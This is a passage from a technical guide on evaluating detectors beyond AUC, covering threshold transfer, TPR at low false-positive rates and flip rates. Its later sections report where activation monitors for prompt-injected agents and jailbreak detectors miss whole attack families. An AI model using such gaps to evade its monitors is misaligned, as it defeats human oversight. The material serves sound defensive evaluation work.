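The TPR at the old threshold is 9% whether all the scores fall or only those of the positives. Refitting the threshold to the original FPR restores the TPR to 37% if all the scores fell, but leaves it at 9% if only the positives' scores did. Refitting never helps against an attack that changes only the positives' scores, because FPR depends only on the negatives and the refitted threshold is therefore the same as the old one. When the negatives' scores rise, the old threshold produces more false alarms, and refitting to remove them loses three-quarters of the detections.

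The clean data in step 1 must be new to the classifier. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that rejects sounds too far from a reference set of true coughs. The developers used the same validation data to build the reference set and to set the threshold, so the true coughs in that data were unusually close to the reference, at an average distance of 30.8. In the test data the average was 44.7, beyond the threshold of 39.5, and the detector rejected many real coughs. Its F1 score fell from 82.0% to 34.3%. The paper concludes that the distance measure's AUC of 0.86 is the honest summary of its value. The AUC is fair to the measure, but it doesn't reflect the failure of the threshold, which a clinic would also have installed.

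Many papers skip step 3 without making this obvious. A "TPR at 5% FPR" usually comes from the test set's ROC curve, so it is a refitted result. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a study of detectors of machine-written text, reports both refitted and frozen-threshold results. It set thresholds for a 5% FPR on the GEN corpus, then applied them unchanged to another corpus, DetectRL-X. The table shows three of its eight detectors. Clean TPR is measured on GEN's test set at the frozen threshold.

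| Detector | AUC drop | Clean TPR | Carried-over FPR | Carried-over TPR | Refitted TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempTest | −0.288 | 20% | 23% | 54% | 22% |
| NTS | −0.050 | 32% | 24% | 57% | 20% |
| CPD | 0.023 | 78% | 7% | 70% | 66% |

TempTest and NTS had higher AUCs on the new corpus, and at their old thresholds they also caught far more machine texts. But they flagged almost a quarter of the human texts, about five times the 5% target. When the threshold was reset to give a 5% FPR on the new corpus, NTS caught only 20% of machine texts, fewer than before. Across all eight detectors, the old thresholds gave FPRs from 4% to 30%.

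Some papers use neither kind of threshold and keep the default of 0.5. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) compared classifiers for childhood pneumonia. Replacing the default with a threshold set on validation data changed balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and 1 − FPR) by 0.090 on average, more than changing the network's architecture did. A robustness figure that depends on a threshold therefore means little unless the paper explains where the threshold came from.

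### A threshold that failed while the ranking held

Phishing filters illustrate the whole procedure. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on older public email and set their thresholds to flag 1% of legitimate messages. They then applied the detectors, at those thresholds, to DataPhish 2025, a recent collection of emails written by people and language models. The first three detectors in the table learned from both phishing and legitimate mail. The fourth, the researchers' own CyberCane, scores an email by its resemblance to known phishing, along with some fixed rules.

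| Detector | AUC on new mail | Carried-over FPR | Carried-over TPR | Refitted TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.977 | 22.9% | 98.2% | 67.8% |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 0.984 | 20.2% | 99.7% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings, nearest neighbours | 0.989 | 22.5% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| CyberCane | 0.954 | 5.4% | 86.4% | 73.2% |

A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms from any of the first three detectors, instead of the 100 it had planned for. If the hospital had chosen by AUC, it would have picked the nearest-neighbour detector, whose FPR was 22 times the target. CyberCane has the lowest AUC of the four but by far the smallest excess of false alarms.

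Hakim and colleagues attribute the excess to the thresholds, not the ranking. The AUCs support this, but the last column suggests that the thresholds explain only part of the excess. Trained detectors are nearly perfect on held-out mail from the old collections, but on the new mail they miss between a quarter and a third of phishing at a 1% FPR, even with the best possible threshold. The new mail is probably harder to rank at that limit, as well as having different scores.

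The shift came from the legitimate mail. When Hakim and colleagues kept the legitimate mail the same and replaced only the human-written phishing with machine-written phishing, no detector's FPR exceeded 1.2%. The FPR also depended heavily on which clean data they used to set the thresholds. The word-frequency detector flagged 8.8% of the new legitimate mail with thresholds from a broad sample of old mailing-list traffic, but 71.7% with thresholds from a single academic mailing list. Thresholds set on the new mail kept the average FPR on the old mail within the 1% target. A threshold's successful transfer from one dataset to another is therefore no evidence that the reverse will work.

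Hakim and colleagues call this problem a failure of "calibration transfer", and *Beyond AUROC* uses the same term for jailbreak detectors. The term refers to the threshold, and a classifier can have this problem whether or not its scores work as probabilities.

### Four changes that can break a limit

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) worked out which changes in the data can make a transferred threshold exceed its limit. Their detectors find cars in LiDAR scans, the clouds of points that a vehicle's laser sensor records. Each detection gets an uncertainty score, and the system discards those above a threshold. In binary classification terms, wrong detections are the positives, and discarding a detection means flagging it. The limit applies to the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each scan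 and then averaged over scans.

| Change | Does AUC register it? | Can a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scores of correct and wrong detections overlap more | Yes | Partly |
| A larger share of detections is wrong | No | Partly |
| All scores move up or down | No | Yes |
| Wrong detections fall in different scans | No | Partly |

"Partly" means that a stricter threshold can usually meet the limit again, but only by discarding more correct detections. A larger share of wrong detections is a change in prevalence, which would not affect AUC or a limit on FPR. It matters here because the limit is on errors among the accepted detections. The spread of detections over scans also matters, because the average gives every scan equal weight. A wrong detection therefore counts for more when it is the only one accepted in its scan than when it is one of twenty.

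Patel and Jung found examples in two public driving datasets where thresholds set to keep the share of wrong detections below 10% no longer did so. In one dataset, KITTI, AUC fell from 0.915 for near objects to 0.845 for far ones, so the drop in AUC was a warning. In rain, the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose to 17%, from 9% in clear weather, even though AUC was slightly higher (0.856 against 0.844). More of the detections overall were wrong in rain (42% against 33%), and they were distributed differently across the scans.

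A threshold from the other dataset, nuScenes, failed on KITTI even though AUC was much higher on KITTI (0.905 against 0.749). Scores on KITTI were lower, with a median of 0.12 for correct detections instead of 0.23, so the threshold let through about 25% of wrong detections instead of 8%. However, each dataset had its own trained detector, so the threshold was moved between two detectors, which is a harsher test than taking one detector to a new place.

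These breaches are less certain than the list of causes. The tests that found them treat each scan as independent, but successive scans from one drive show the same cars on the same road. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of scans, only 5 of their 240 tests were conclusive, and none showed a broken limit. The examples show that AUC can miss such changes, but they don't show how often thresholds fail on the road.

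They also found that a threshold can meet a limit and still be useless. With a stricter limit of 1%, the transferred thresholds that passed kept at most 29% of correct detections. A threshold that discards everything would also pass, so an evaluator should always report how many correct detections the threshold keeps.

### ROC curves coloured by threshold

An ordinary ROC curve does not show which threshold produced each point, so a shift in all the scores does not change it. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) colours the curve by threshold to show this information.

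When every score from the simulated detector rises by 1, the curve stays the same, but the colours marking the thresholds move along it. The point at 1% FPR and 37% TPR has the colour for 2.33 before the rise and the colour for 3.33 after it. The colour for the old threshold, 2.33, is now at 9.2% FPR and 75% TPR. When ranking gets worse, the line itself moves towards the diagonal.

Roberts and colleagues also propose a single number for this drift. At each threshold t between 0 and 1, they compare the two rates on the two datasets, and then add up the squared differences:

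drift = ∫₀¹ [(TPR₁(t) − TPR₂(t))² + (FPR₁(t) − FPR₂(t))²] dt

For the simulated detector at 2.33, the part in square brackets is 0.378² + 0.082² = 0.15, although the AUC drop is zero. The full calculation would first need the detector's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Its result is useful to a developer who hasn't yet chosen a threshold but, like AUC, it includes thresholds that nobody would use. An operator who already has a threshold learns more from the two realised rates.

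### How many negatives a threshold needs

Setting a threshold on too few examples can also make it fail. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how well thresholds hold for activation monitors, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In one test, an AI agent read a document containing planted instructions, and the monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if a monitor flagged any safe attempt in a case, and a detection if it flagged any unsafe one.

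One monitor had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold locked in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two others, with AUCs of about 0.80, raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were set for a 10% false-alarm rate but produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. If the test cases had come from the same population as the earlier ones, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been 0.002.

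The contrast between an AUC of 0.92 and zero detections arises partly because the AUC compares single attempts, while the alarm counts concern whole cases. A case with ten attempts gives the monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm. If it flagged 5% of safe attempts independently, it would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of cases with ten safe attempts. A 5% limit per case therefore requires a much higher threshold than a 5% limit per attempt. This monitor also raised no false alarms in the 75 cases with a safe attempt, so a slightly lower threshold might have caught something, but the threshold would have to be refitted to find out. The sample was also small, with 38 positive cases against the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Even so, zero detections in 38 cases makes a true detection rate above about 9% unlikely.

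Gao also gives the smallest number of negatives that can support a threshold. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%. The most cautious threshold that the data can supply is the highest score among m clean negatives. It is too low only if more than 5% of all negatives would score above it, which requires all m sampled negatives to have missed that top 5%. The chance of this is at most 0.95ᵐ, so the operator needs

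0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

A 5% limit therefore requires at least 59 negatives, a 10% limit requires 29, and a 1% limit requires 299. With fewer, no finite threshold can guarantee the limit. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 independent negatives were available, so the monitor could not flag anything and its FPR was necessarily zero.

A threshold set from only 59 negatives can miss many positives. In the simulated detector, the exact threshold for a 5% FPR is 1.64, which catches 64% of positives. The highest of 59 negatives will typically be near 2.3, where the TPR is only about 38%. With more negatives, the operator can use a lower-ranked score as the threshold and miss fewer positives. With 100, Gao could use the second highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth highest for a 10% limit.

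The negatives must be independent, so ten attempts at one case, or a hundred scans from one drive, don't count as ten or a hundred negatives. They must also come from the population that the classifier will be used on, because the guarantee covers sampling error but not a shift in the population. Gao's threshold for a 10% false positive rate was set on 100 negatives and had a 95% upper bound of 8.9%, but the actual rate was 18.7%.

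### Attack success and flipped verdicts

When each attacked item has a clean original, an evaluator can also count how many verdicts the attack changed. The attack success rate is usually the share of positives flagged before the attack that escape afterwards:

attack success rate = (flagged before and missed after) / (flagged before)

Lowering every positive's score by 1 makes the simulated detector miss 75% of the positives it had caught. The result is the same if the negatives' scores also fall by 1, although the AUC drop is then zero. The percentage missed depends on the threshold, and at a threshold of 1.64 it is 59%.

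Some evaluators instead report the share of all attacked positives that escape, including those the classifier would have missed anyway. Hakim and colleagues padded each phishing email with an equal length of legitimate text, and CyberCane's TPR at the unchanged threshold fell from 86.4% to 51.7%. So 48% of the padded emails got through, but 14% had got through without padding. Of the emails CyberCane caught without padding, at least 40% escaped when padded. Neither rate counts false alarms, so a filter that flags every email would have an attack success rate of zero.

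The flip rate is the share of items, across both classes, whose verdict changes after an alteration that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Verdicts can flip even when no other measure changes. Suppose an alteration to the eight-example classifier's inputs swaps the scores of the positives at 0.7 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. AUC, TPR and FPR stay the same, but two of the eight verdicts flip. If the items are job applications or student essays, two people receive a different decision for no good reason.

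Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove that a detector's AUC does not limit its flip rate. They studied detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Let m be the distance between an item's score and the threshold, and c the change that an alteration causes in the score. A verdict flips if the change is larger than the distance and goes towards the threshold. If changes are equally likely in either direction and don't depend on m, half of the large enough ones go the right way, which gives

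flip rate ≥ ½ × Pr(|m| ≤ |c|)

The right-hand side depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. If the scores are normally distributed around the threshold, a change of half a standard deviation flips at least 19% of verdicts, and a change of one standard deviation flips at least 34%.

AUC does not measure how closely scores crowd around the threshold. A detector that gives every positive 0.51 and every negative 0.49 has an AUC of 1, and so does one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If an alteration lowers every score by 0.05, both AUCs stay at 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first detector now misses every positive, while the second still misses none.

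A flip rate needs a baseline, because some detectors give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next. Mohammad and colleagues repeated their tests with different random seeds and found that more than 80% of the instability came from the seeds, although they had predicted that alterations would cause many flips. An evaluator should therefore rerun the unaltered items and subtract their flip rate from that of the altered items. A classifier that gives every item the same verdict would also have a low flip rate, so Mohammad and colleagues separately check that verdicts change when the correct answer changes.

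### When the operator cannot refit

An operator who has labelled data from the new conditions can correct a misplaced threshold by choosing a new one. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a text detector separated the classes well on a new kind of text but caught only 48.0% of machine texts at the default threshold. The paper treats the result of refitting the threshold on the test texts as an "oracle ceiling", a level that an operator without labels for those texts can't count on reaching.

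To check a limit on false alarms, the operator needs labelled negatives, which can be the hardest to get. Hakim and colleagues point out that privacy rules make it difficult for a hospital to collect and share its own legitimate email. If the hospital has such mail, they recommend an ordinary trained detector.

Unlabelled data are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If 10% of the simulated detector's inputs are positive, it flags 4.6% of all inputs. If all scores then rise by 1, it flags 15.8%. The flag rate would also reach 15.8% if the scores hadn't shifted but the share of positives had risen to 41%, so an operator who watches only this rate can't tell which change occurred.

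Hakim and colleagues tried to refit the threshold by fitting two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled mail. They assumed that the lower-scoring curve represented legitimate mail and set the threshold to flag 1% of it. This worked fairly well on the older collections. In the four transfers where trained detectors had flagged between 8% and 58% of legitimate mail, the best of them now flagged between 0.9% and 3.4%. On DataPhish, the best trained detector still flagged 5.0% with one of the three sources of old mail and 8.3% with another. The method relies on the scores forming two recognisable groups, but the simulated detector's two classes overlap so much that an equal mixture of them has only one peak.

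Another approach is to leave a margin when setting the threshold. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks machine-written medical summaries for omissions, used thresholds from one dataset on another and stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers, reaching 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had started well inside the limit, which absorbed most of the shift, but they were inefficient on the new data. A margin can also sharply lower the TPR. A threshold of 3.33 would protect the simulated detector against a rise of 1, but it would cut the TPR on clean data from 37% to 9%. And a margin can be too small. When Hakim and colleagues set thresholds above every legitimate email in their validation data, the best trained detector still flagged 8.9% of the new ones.

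Developers can also design scores that shift less. CyberCane's scores don't depend on any collection of legitimate mail, which is probably why its threshold transferred better. The text detector CPD divides its raw score by the amount of variation a language model predicts for that text. Compared with a plain average over the words, this reduced the carried-over FPR on DetectRL-X from 11.9% to 7.0%, but also reduced the TPR on GEN from 84% to 78%.

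Checking a threshold takes much less data than refitting it. Setting one for a 1% FPR with 95% confidence takes at least 299 labelled negatives. But if the scores have risen by 1 and the true FPR is 9.2%, a sample of 50 negatives has an 85% chance of containing three or more false alarms, compared with 1.4% if the FPR were still 1%. An operator who can label only 50 negatives can usually detect a shift of this size, and can then switch the classifier off or send its verdicts to a person while collecting enough negatives to refit the threshold.

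## Measuring detection at low false-positive rates

An operator who can accept false alarms on at most 1% of negatives uses only the part of the ROC curve where FPR is between 0 and 0.01. TPR cannot exceed 1, so the area under this part is at most 0.01. If an attack reduced TPR to 0 there and left the rest of the curve unchanged, AUC would fall by no more than 0.01.

For the simulated detector, the area under the ROC curve below a 1% FPR is only 0.0026. The threshold for a 1% FPR is 2.33. If an attack lowers the score of every positive above this threshold to just below it, the TPR at a 1% FPR falls from 37% to zero. But each of those positives still outscores 99% of negatives, so AUC falls only from 0.921 to 0.919, a change too small for most tests to detect.

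An attack can also lower AUC without changing the TPR at 1% FPR. If it left the 37% of positives detected at that rate alone and pushed the other 63% below every negative, AUC would fall to 0.37, but the TPR would still be 37%.

### Two attacks with the same AUC drop

More ordinary attacks can also lower AUC equally but have different effects at low FPRs. Suppose one attack on the simulated detector makes 20% of the positives look exactly like negatives and doesn't affect the rest, while another lowers all the positives' scores evenly, reducing their mean from 2 to 1.39.

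AUC after hiding 20% of positives = 0.8 × 0.921 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.837

AUC after weakening all positives = Φ(1.39/√2) = 0.837

The AUC drop is 0.084 in both cases. The table shows the TPR at four FPRs.

| FPR | No attack | 20% of positives hidden | All positives weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 11% | 4% |
| 1% | 37% | 30% | 17% |
| 5% | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 92% |

Hiding 20% of the positives removes about a fifth of the detector's detections at any low FPR. Weakening all of them removes more than half at 1% FPR, because few positives scored far enough above the threshold to stay above it. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 30%. The curve for weakened positives is higher to the right of that point and makes up the area it lost to the left, but this doesn't help an operator who can accept an FPR of at most 1%.

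Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, found a similar contrast between real detectors. They had four language models rewrite 1,800 human texts and write new texts on the same topics. The table compares detection of the new texts and the rewritten ones, using the human texts as negatives in both cases.

| Detector | AUC drop | TPR at 1% FPR, new texts | TPR at 1% FPR, rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|---|
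| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.117 | 91.2% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 0.316 | 93.5% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 0.318 | 66.8% | 12.2% |

AUC fell by almost the same amount for Binoculars and RADAR, but TPR fell by 78 points for Binoculars and 55 for RADAR. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell little more than a third as much as RADAR's, but its TPR fell more, by 60 points. BERT-Defense's AUC rose by 0.243, but it caught only about 1% of the rewritten texts, so the gain had no practical value. In these figures, a human draft rewritten by a model counts as a positive, but a school that allows such editing would consider a flag on that draft a false alarm.

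### TPR at a fixed FPR and partial AUC

To find the TPR at a fixed FPR of α, an evaluator looks for the score t that a share α of the negatives exceed, then counts the positives above it:

TPR at FPR α = Pr(s⁺ > t), where Pr(s⁻ > t) = α

McNeil and Hanley (1984) described the TPR at a fixed FPR for radiologists and showed how to calculate its confidence limits. They also described the FPR at a fixed TPR. For a robustness test, the evaluator subtracts the TPR on the attacked set from the TPR on the clean set, and states whether they kept the threshold from the clean set or refitted it.

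A partial AUC covers a range of FPRs instead of a single one. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed it for comparisons in which only some false-positive rates matter. For FPRs from 0 to β,

partial AUC = ∫₀^β TPR(f) df

Dividing this by β gives the average TPR over the range. McClish's standardisation instead rescales the area so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1:

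standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

Here β²/2 is the area under the diagonal, and β is the area for a perfect classifier. These are the results for the simulated detector with β = 0.01.

| | AUC | Partial AUC | Average TPR | Standardised partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.921 | 0.0026 | 26% | 0.63 |
| 20% of positives hidden | 0.837 | 0.0021 | 21% | 0.60 |
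| All positives weakened | 0.837 | 0.0011 | 11% | 0.55 |

Partial AUC distinguishes the two attacks, but the standardised version makes both look mild. Weakening all the positives lowers the standardised partial AUC by only 0.08, although the average TPR falls by more than half. Standardised partial AUC also can't be compared with ordinary AUC, since the same unattacked detector has a standardised partial AUC of 0.63 and an ordinary AUC of 0.921.

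The part of the ROC curve that is measured can determine whether two classifiers appear to differ. In their paper on *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) compared two predictors of a poor outcome in 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage. For FPRs up to 10%, a neurological scale had a partial AUC of 0.031 and a blood protein had 0.030, out of a possible 0.1. Where TPR is above 90%, the scale had 0.043 and the protein had 0.014, a statistically significant difference. The researchers wanted a test with few false alarms, so they disregarded the second comparison. An evaluator who chose the range after seeing the curves could have reported either result.

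Comparing partial AUCs can also give a different result from comparing TPRs at the upper end of the same FPR range. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* recounts an example from McClish, in which one person read CT scans with and without the patient's history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

An ordinary ROC plot makes low false-positive rates (FPRs) hard to see. If the plot is 10 centimetres wide, all FPRs up to 1% fit into one millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives equal width to each tenfold increase, so on a plot from 0.001% to 100%, the FPRs below 1% take up three-fifths of the width. The axis should start no lower than the smallest FPR above zero that the data can measure, which with 600 negatives is 1 in 600, or about 0.17%.

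### The argument from membership inference

In machine-learning security, the case for measuring TPR at low FPRs came largely from research on membership inference, the task of determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker runs the classifier, and the training records are the positives. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, objected that studies didn't report the attacks' high false-alarm rates. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, then argued that average measures such as accuracy and AUC were the wrong way to judge a privacy risk.

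"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" describes two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first completely exposes some people and the second is practically useless. The first attack's AUC is barely above 0.5, because AUC averages over all pairs of positives and negatives, and so few positives hardly affect that average. The attack's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate near zero does show the danger, because the attack identifies those people without false alarms.

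Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack on an image classifier. The attack was 60% accurate, but of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data, only 48% were. It was much better at recognising images the classifier had not been trained on. At every FPR below 20%, its TPR was no better than chance.

Ranking attacks by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. When Carlini and colleagues retested earlier attacks, one with 59.4% accuracy had a TPR of 0.0% at 0.1% FPR, while another with 53.5% accuracy had a TPR of 2.2%. Their own attack reached 8.4%. They recommend reporting TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and always plotting the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale.

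The argument applies only partly to detectors that protect a system, because their operators need to catch most of the positives. A jailbreak detector that catches 2% of jailbreaks has failed. A privacy attacker needs only a few certain successes, so an attack that identifies 2% of training records with few false alarms is a serious breach. Both the operator and the attacker have reason to distrust AUC, because much of the area comes from false-positive rates too high for either to use.

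### Jailbreak detectors with gaps in coverage

*Beyond AUROC* applies this approach to detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. The researchers tested four such detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a simple linear probe) and one based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a prompt's wording is according to a language model. They ran all five with four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) on twelve families of published jailbreak prompts.

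They set each threshold twice, once using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, and once using about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts typed by real users. They then measured the FPR on 500 other ToxicChat prompts.

The curated prompts gave thresholds that were much too low. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. The small size of the Dolly sample doesn't explain this, because thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts produced fewer false alarms. The low thresholds also made MTK look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, it caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks across the twelve families with the Dolly threshold, but only 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold.

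The ToxicChat thresholds brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but revealed large gaps in its coverage. Each cell in the table gives MTK's AUC for a family, followed by its true-positive rate at the threshold intended to give a 5% false-positive rate.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 3% |
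| AutoDAN | 0.969, 94% | 0.984, 96% | 0.925, 11% | 0.961, 74% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58% | 0.960, 86% | 0.928, 12% | 0.957, 79% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 77% | 0.956, 83% | 0.977, 91% | 0.939, 73% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935, 57% | 0.962, 74% | 0.943, 61% | 0.912, 55% |

With Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught only 1 of the 500 SAA prompts. If the scores of the attack and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUC would have given a TPR of about 55% at MTK's FPR. Instead, almost all the SAA prompts outscored most harmless prompts but stayed below the threshold. An operator could lower the threshold so that MTK caught SAA, but this would also cause more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem for HiddenDetect on the same model, which had an AUC of 0.090 for SAA because it ranked the attacks below most harmless prompts.

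These gaps were not limited to MTK or SAA. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a chat model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts where the AUC was 0.85 or higher but the TPR was below 20%. With SAA excluded, 9 pairings still did.

At a stricter false-positive target of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. On Llama-3, MTK's average TPR fell from 74% to 17%. The detectors' ranking could also change. On Llama-2, the perplexity detector had an average AUC of only 0.574, compared with MTK's 0.935, but at the 1% target it caught 17.1% of jailbreaks and MTK caught 12.5%. The perplexity detector caught every SAA prompt but did much worse on jailbreaks written in fluent language. A detector that catches every jailbreak in one family and performs at chance on the rest has a low average AUC, but it can still usefully supplement another detector.

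Coverage also depended on the examples built into a detector. MTK compares each prompt with a stored bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. When the researchers changed only this bank, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They then replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, this raised the TPR for SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, it lowered the TPR for SAA as well as the average for the other families, which fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who changes the examples to improve detection of one family should therefore retest every family.

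The SAA result could have been specific to the test set, because all 500 prompts make the same underlying request. The researchers therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and MTK still detected only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. The twelve families are all published attacks that nobody adapted to these detectors, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The TPRs also measure the share of attack prompts detected, not the harm prevented. Many of the prompts might not have produced anything dangerous, since a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had called harmful found only 3 that could help someone do harm.

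### Noise, budgets and cliffs

One objection to TPR at a fixed FPR is that it's much noisier than AUC. At 1% FPR, 600 negatives leave only six above the threshold, and a different sample could move the threshold considerably. For separate random samples of n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the standard error is approximately

SE² = TPR(1 − TPR) / n₊ + r² × α(1 − α) / n₋

where r is the slope of the ROC curve at FPR α. The first term is the usual error of a percentage, and the second comes from the uncertain threshold. For the simulated detector at 1% FPR, r is about 14, so raising the FPR by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 1.4 points of TPR. With 600 positives and 600 negatives, the standard error is 0.061, and the 95% interval for the TPR of 37% runs from about 25% to 49%. The interval for the AUC is only 0.921 ± 0.016.

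Published studies also report wider intervals for the TPR than for the AUC. For Fast-DetectGPT on rewritten human text, Perrone and Romano give an interval of 26% to 35% for the TPR and 0.868 to 0.879 for the AUC. In the haemorrhage data, which cover only 141 patients, Robin and colleagues found an interval of 33% to 69% for the neurological scale's TPR at 10% FPR.

Most of the error for the simulated detector comes from estimating the threshold, so adding negatives is the best way to reduce it. With 10,000 negatives and the same 600 positives, the interval shrinks from ±12 points to ±5. Negatives are often easier to collect than positives, as with human text written before language models existed. A bootstrap interval includes the threshold error only if the evaluator recomputes the threshold in every resample.

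More test data won't remove the variation between training runs. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained detectors on text from several OpenAI and Anthropic models and checked their FPRs on millions of human documents. Three detectors that differed only in their random starting point caught 7.7%, 16.4% and 90.0% of texts by GPT-4o at 0.1% FPR. With that many human documents, a poorly estimated threshold is unlikely to explain the spread. David attributes it mainly to limited training data, short texts and a training method that was sensitive to small changes.

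David's results also illustrate a second objection, that the conclusion depends on the chosen FPR. All three detectors could catch 90% of GPT-4o texts at an FPR below 1%, so they would look almost equally good at 1%, but two of them seem nearly useless at 0.1%. Either FPR can be reasonable. A university that checks 100,000 essays students wrote themselves would wrongly accuse about 1,000 students at 1% and about 100 at 0.1%. An evaluator who doesn't know how the detector will be used can report the TPR at several FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

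The third objection is that TPR can jump where many positives have nearly the same score. With Llama-2, MTK's TPR for SAA was 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4%, but 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. The FPR was measured on 500 harmless prompts, so these rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms, a difference of only 11. The slope r is very large at such a jump, and the usual formula for the standard error is no longer reliable.

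A partial AUC would hide the jump by averaging over it. If every SAA prompt had the same score, and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher, the AUC would be 0.942, the same as for MTK. The average TPR for FPRs up to 10% would be 42%, even though the detector would catch either all the SAA prompts or none at any given threshold. A plot of the curve on a logarithmic scale shows the jump. An operator can also see from it that accepting a slightly higher FPR would catch the whole family, and that a small rise in the threshold could lose it again.

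### How current benchmarks set the FPR

Deepfake benchmarks still rely mainly on AUC. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors designed for images also work on video, uses AUC as its main measure and adds average precision, a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds. Neither measure sets a limit on false positives. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also uses AUC as its main measure, but emphasises TPR at 1% FPR because wrongly flagging authentic media has serious consequences.

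Benchmarks for machine-written text more often set an explicit FPR. Perrone and Romano use TPR at 1% FPR as their main measure and AUC as a secondary one. They calculate TPR separately for each pairing of text collection and language model, with 600 human texts as negatives, then average the results. They use the same human texts as negatives for new and rewritten machine text, so the threshold doesn't change between the two. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) adds TPR at 0.1% FPR where a stricter test is informative.

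A 5% false-positive rate (FPR) is easier to measure, but it can be too lenient to separate good detectors. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition with 23 submitted detectors, several teams caught over 99% of machine-written texts at 5% FPR. The test covered only kinds of text and language models that the detectors had seen in training. When several detectors score this high, comparing them requires a stricter FPR or unfamiliar text.

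The rule for setting the threshold also matters. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* chooses its frozen thresholds from the scores of 2,000 human and 2,000 machine-written development texts, taking the one with the highest TPR that keeps the FPR within 5%. For the detector CPD, this gave an FPR of 4.95%, or 99 of the 2,000 human texts. Software that interpolates between scores would report a TPR at exactly 5%, even though there may be no threshold with that FPR. The difference is negligible with 2,000 human texts, but with 150 texts and a 1% limit, a real threshold can get no closer than flagging one or two of them, which is an FPR of 0.7% or 1.3%.

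## Checking whether scores still work as probabilities

To apply a threshold, an operator only needs to know whether a score is above it. But many classifiers also present their scores as probabilities. A doctor may quote this probability to a patient, and a moderation system may delete any post with at least a 95% chance of being toxic. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often inputs are positive, so that 80% of the inputs it scores at 80% are positive.

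AUC can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a fault adds 2 to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of every prediction. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUC drop is zero. But a prediction of 50%, which has log-odds of 0, becomes 88%.

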